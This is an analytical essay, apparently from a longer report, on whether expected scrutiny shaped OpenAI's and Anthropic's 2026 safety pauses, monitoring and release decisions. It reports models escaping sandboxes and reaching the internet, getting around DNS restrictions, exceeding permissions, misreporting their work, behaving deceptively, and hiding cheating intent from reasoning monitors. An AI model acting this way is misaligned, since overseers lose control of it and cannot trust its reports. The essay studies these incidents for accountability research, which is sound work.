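The new monitoring requirements help a little to distinguish the two reasons. OpenAI began to require monitoring of all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the finding of 7 August, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. The attack may explain the general requirement, but the extra one for Astra followed from what OpenAI had learned about that model. OpenAI might have added it even without a framework, because Astra looked more dangerous.

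OpenAI says the worrying test results had come in over the few days before the announcement. That explains the timing better than the EU's power to fine developers of the most powerful models, which also fits because it began on 2 August, five days before the announcement.

OpenAI could expect politicians to ask about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Rep. Lieu's office was also publicising a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Telling the government and the public made it harder for OpenAI to resume quietly, so the announcement worked as a soft commitment device, even if OpenAI didn't intend it as one.

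OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) similarly reports that the company presented them as part of a broader tightening. Yet in its post, OpenAI names the attack as one of the two developments behind its decisions. Both accounts can be true, but a company that may have to defend itself in court has a reason to describe a new safeguard as an improvement rather than a fix for an earlier failure.

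The pause and the new safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. At that rate, monitoring $200 million of computing would cost $40 million, the most that the team in the earlier example would spend on its monitor. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

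### Limits on Astra's hacking abilities

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. It concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI could have dismissed the result for that reason, but it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also exploited two previously unreported flaws. Karnofsky described heavy pressure at Anthropic to find that models fell short of a threshold, but reaching that threshold might have meant a pause of several years. OpenAI faced a delay of some weeks, which may have made it easier to admit what Astra could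 do.

OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies in its trusted-access programme, according to Fortune (2026). It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. It also warned that safety checks would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", but OpenAI had not made its original schedule clear, so outsiders can't easily check how many.

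Fear of later judgment is only one possible reason for these limits. OpenAI says it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Criminals could also use an unrestricted Astra against OpenAI's customers, which would hurt its business even without a regulator.

The attack on Hugging Face clearly influenced one of the tests. OpenAI built "honeypots" from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack. These are traps that reveal whether a model will try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

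In a less reassuring test, the British AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. Both results could be right, because the two tests put the models in different situations. But a model that avoids repeating July's attack may still attempt another kind, and OpenAI had the most reason to prepare for the kind that had been widely reported.

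### Pauses after models escaped

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to begin its own investigation in July. The investigation found three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. OSHA's press releases seem to have had a similar effect on neighbouring factories, although Anthropic may have been looking for an unknown danger rather than trying to avoid bad publicity.

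Anthropic then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are the sets of tasks and tools in which its unreleased models practise. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments were still awaiting human review. It had also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. The pause made the evaluations safer to run but temporarily reduced what outsiders could learn. Those had also resumed, under new rules. Evaluators must now check, for example, that a task is solvable, because a model is more likely to look for a way around an impossible one.

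The rivalry between the companies may have affected what Anthropic announced. OpenAI had announced its own pause thirteen days earlier, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) immediately compared the two. But Anthropic had begun its pause well before publishing the post, so its own incidents explain the pause better than OpenAI's announcement does.

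Neither company stopped everything. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about this time, and suggests that the model had finished training earlier. If so, the training pause could delay only later models. An outsider looking at Anthropic's release dates wouldn't have noticed the pause.

OpenAI had to stop again in September. On the 20th, a research model that was supposed to be training offline got around the restrictions on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

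In August OpenAI had published a standard for the most serious alerts. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. If the 20 September alert was one of these, the monitor worked but the response took far too long. We can make that comparison only because OpenAI had written down the limit beforehand.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the test environments. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also said it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

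OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who thought the 11-day pause was too short could not object until three weeks after it had ended. The engineering changes still look substantial. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. A second escape within three months probably did more to persuade the company than any audit.

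### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model misreported what it had done or exceeded its permissions, and that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

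This decision departed from the commercial plan more clearly than any other in the table. OpenAI had planned a launch month but cancelled the launch the day before its developer conference. A different model had escaped on 20 September, so that incident doesn't directly explain the decision, but it may have made OpenAI more reluctant to release a model that exceeded its permissions.

Customers wouldn't have wanted the model either, which weakens this case. Mint explains that OpenAI was trying to make the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, which also made it harder to keep within bounds. Someone who asks an AI agent to reorganise the company accounts needs to know what it actually did. OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 even if it had expected no outside judgment, just as the team in the earlier example would build its monitor if that saved enough in repairs.

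On 17 November, seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have met the same standard because it was only slightly worse than GPT-6, while GPT-6.1 was much worse, or OpenAI may have lowered the standard. To find out, an outsider would need GPT-6.1's and GPT-6.2's scores on the same test, the pass mark, and the date OpenAI set it.

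OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release something by then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. California sued on Monday, and the model came out on Tuesday. The suit evidently didn't stop the launch, though OpenAI had little time to respond to it.

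### Precautions before anyone had complained

Anthropic made some of its most expensive changes before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on the model Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the ones in use for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of these environments, which they reinstated only after fixing the problems. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

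Anthropic's stated reasons are mainly technical. Faulty environments teach models to cheat, and the company thought its exposure to attackers was growing faster than its defences. To test the danger of faulty environments, it later trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. A developer could therefore want environments without these faults even if it expected no inspection.

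Anthropic published this account on 31 August, when it had incidents to explain and a reason to show that it had been careful beforehand. The company also admits that the spring work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is the kind of environment where the July incidents happened.

The only immediate use of some precautions is to make later checks possible. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. OpenAI says it hides this reasoning from the automated graders that score a model's work during training. If a grader lowered a model's score for writing that it would fake a test result, the model could learn either to stop faking results or to fake them without writing about it.

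In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but hid its intentions. By not penalising such reasoning, OpenAI gives up one way to correct a model now so that people can still catch its misbehaviour later. Those people are usually OpenAI's own monitoring staff, but outside evaluators who read the records also benefit.

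Developers can easily break this practice by accident. Anthropic also tries to follow it, but found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the reasoning. It added technical barriers during the April freeze. Even where graders never see the reasoning, monitoring it may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

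### Having to argue for a training run

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI treats them as a goal because it doubts that an argument about an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one about a reactor.

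卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the safety procedure for a training run. After the team writes its case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

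Much of this fits the experiments on accountability, because the team knows before the run continues that it will have to justify itself to someone whose task is to disagree. A team that has spent months preparing the run will still be tempted to defend it, so the dissenter should ideally start before the case is finished.

The automatic stop might also have helped on 20 September, but only if it covered slow decisions as well as unanswered alerts. Otherwise, staff could have acknowledged the alert promptly and then debated it for two hours while the run continued.

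Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas a nuclear operator has to convince a regulator. The vetoes therefore can't do much about a commercial pressure that all the executives feel. In its November account, OpenAI says that safety cases and its other new requirements slow releases. A list of runs that an executive stopped or a dissenter changed would make this claim easier to believe, even without technical details.

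Some precautions could also reduce what the public sees. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays interviews by Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future models inside the companies, or halting the training of more advanced ones. Anthropic said that, to improve safety, it had delayed a stage of pretraining, the early phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. It acknowledged that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk. Neither company had announced a general halt by 24 November. If they keep more models internal, evaluators who test only public releases will have less to examine.

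### Releases that scrutiny didn't delay

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card), although it had promised governments that it would report on its models' capabilities and limits. It published a short card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available.

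The explanation has some merit, because a company can learn from an early release, and a late report doesn't mean it skipped the tests. But Google had offered the experimental version free to everyone within days. Users faced the same risks whatever Google called the release, and outside experts had no report to check.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it wouldn't publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. The argument is reasonable for the most extreme dangers, since a weaker model adds little to what stronger ones already make possible. It is less convincing for everyday failures, such as bad advice or poor resistance to jailbreaks, which a weaker model can have just as easily. The next month, OpenAI opened a public web page for its safety test results.

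Both companies could expect criticism and received it, but neither withdrew its model or delayed the release until a report was ready. No fine was likely, so *L* was a few days of bad publicity, while each week of delay would have given customers time to try a competitor. xAI made a similar choice when it released Grok 4 that July. Expecting to be judged changed very little in these cases, even though writing a report costs far less than pausing a training run.

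SB 53 has since required large developers to publish such reports, and OpenAI promised a system card for GPT-6 Astra at launch. The law may have prompted this promise, but OpenAI already published cards for most of its flagship models. A fairer test would compare less prominent models, such as GPT-4.1, before and after the law took effect, and count how many days late each report was.

### What would show that judgment made the difference

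Dated internal plans would be the most direct evidence of why a decision changed. If a company's June plan gave a release date and a safety budget, and the only important change by August was that an outside evaluator had agreed to come, any new delay would be easier to attribute to the expected evaluation. Plans also slip because software is late, so the record should include the reasons staff gave at the time. California's lawsuit could make some of these documents public. For the shelving of GPT-6.1, the most useful document would show who argued for shelving it and whether they mentioned regulators, customers or both.

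Researchers could also compare models whose duties begin at different times. The EU gave older models extra time to comply, so the same company has been working on some models with an immediate duty and others with a distant one. Researchers would have to allow for the fact that companies put more work into their newest models anyway. Comparing states or countries is less promising and won't help much, because a company usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a duty in New York affects what people in Texas get.

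Researchers can compare AI models just above and just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, much like the comparison of fines on either side of OSHA's cutoff. If safeguards improve sharply at the threshold, the law is a likely cause. But developers know where the threshold is and can stop training just short of it. A cluster of models just below 10²⁵ would be evidence that the law had changed engineering decisions, though not in the way lawmakers hoped.

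Researchers could compare audited and unaudited models over time. Suppose developers spend an average of three weeks on safety work before releasing a model in either group. After audits begin, the average rises to seven weeks for audited models and five for unaudited ones. This suggests that two of the four extra weeks for audited models would have been added anyway, perhaps because of an incident like the one in July, and that the audits led to the other two.

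That subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the audits. If OpenAI and its assessors choose the riskiest models to audit, those models would probably have received more work anyway, and the audits would look more effective than they are. Choosing models at random would solve this, at least for smaller updates. The models also share safeguards, so when the team improves its monitor for an audited model, an unaudited one may soon get it too. The audits would then look less effective than they are, because they improved both groups.
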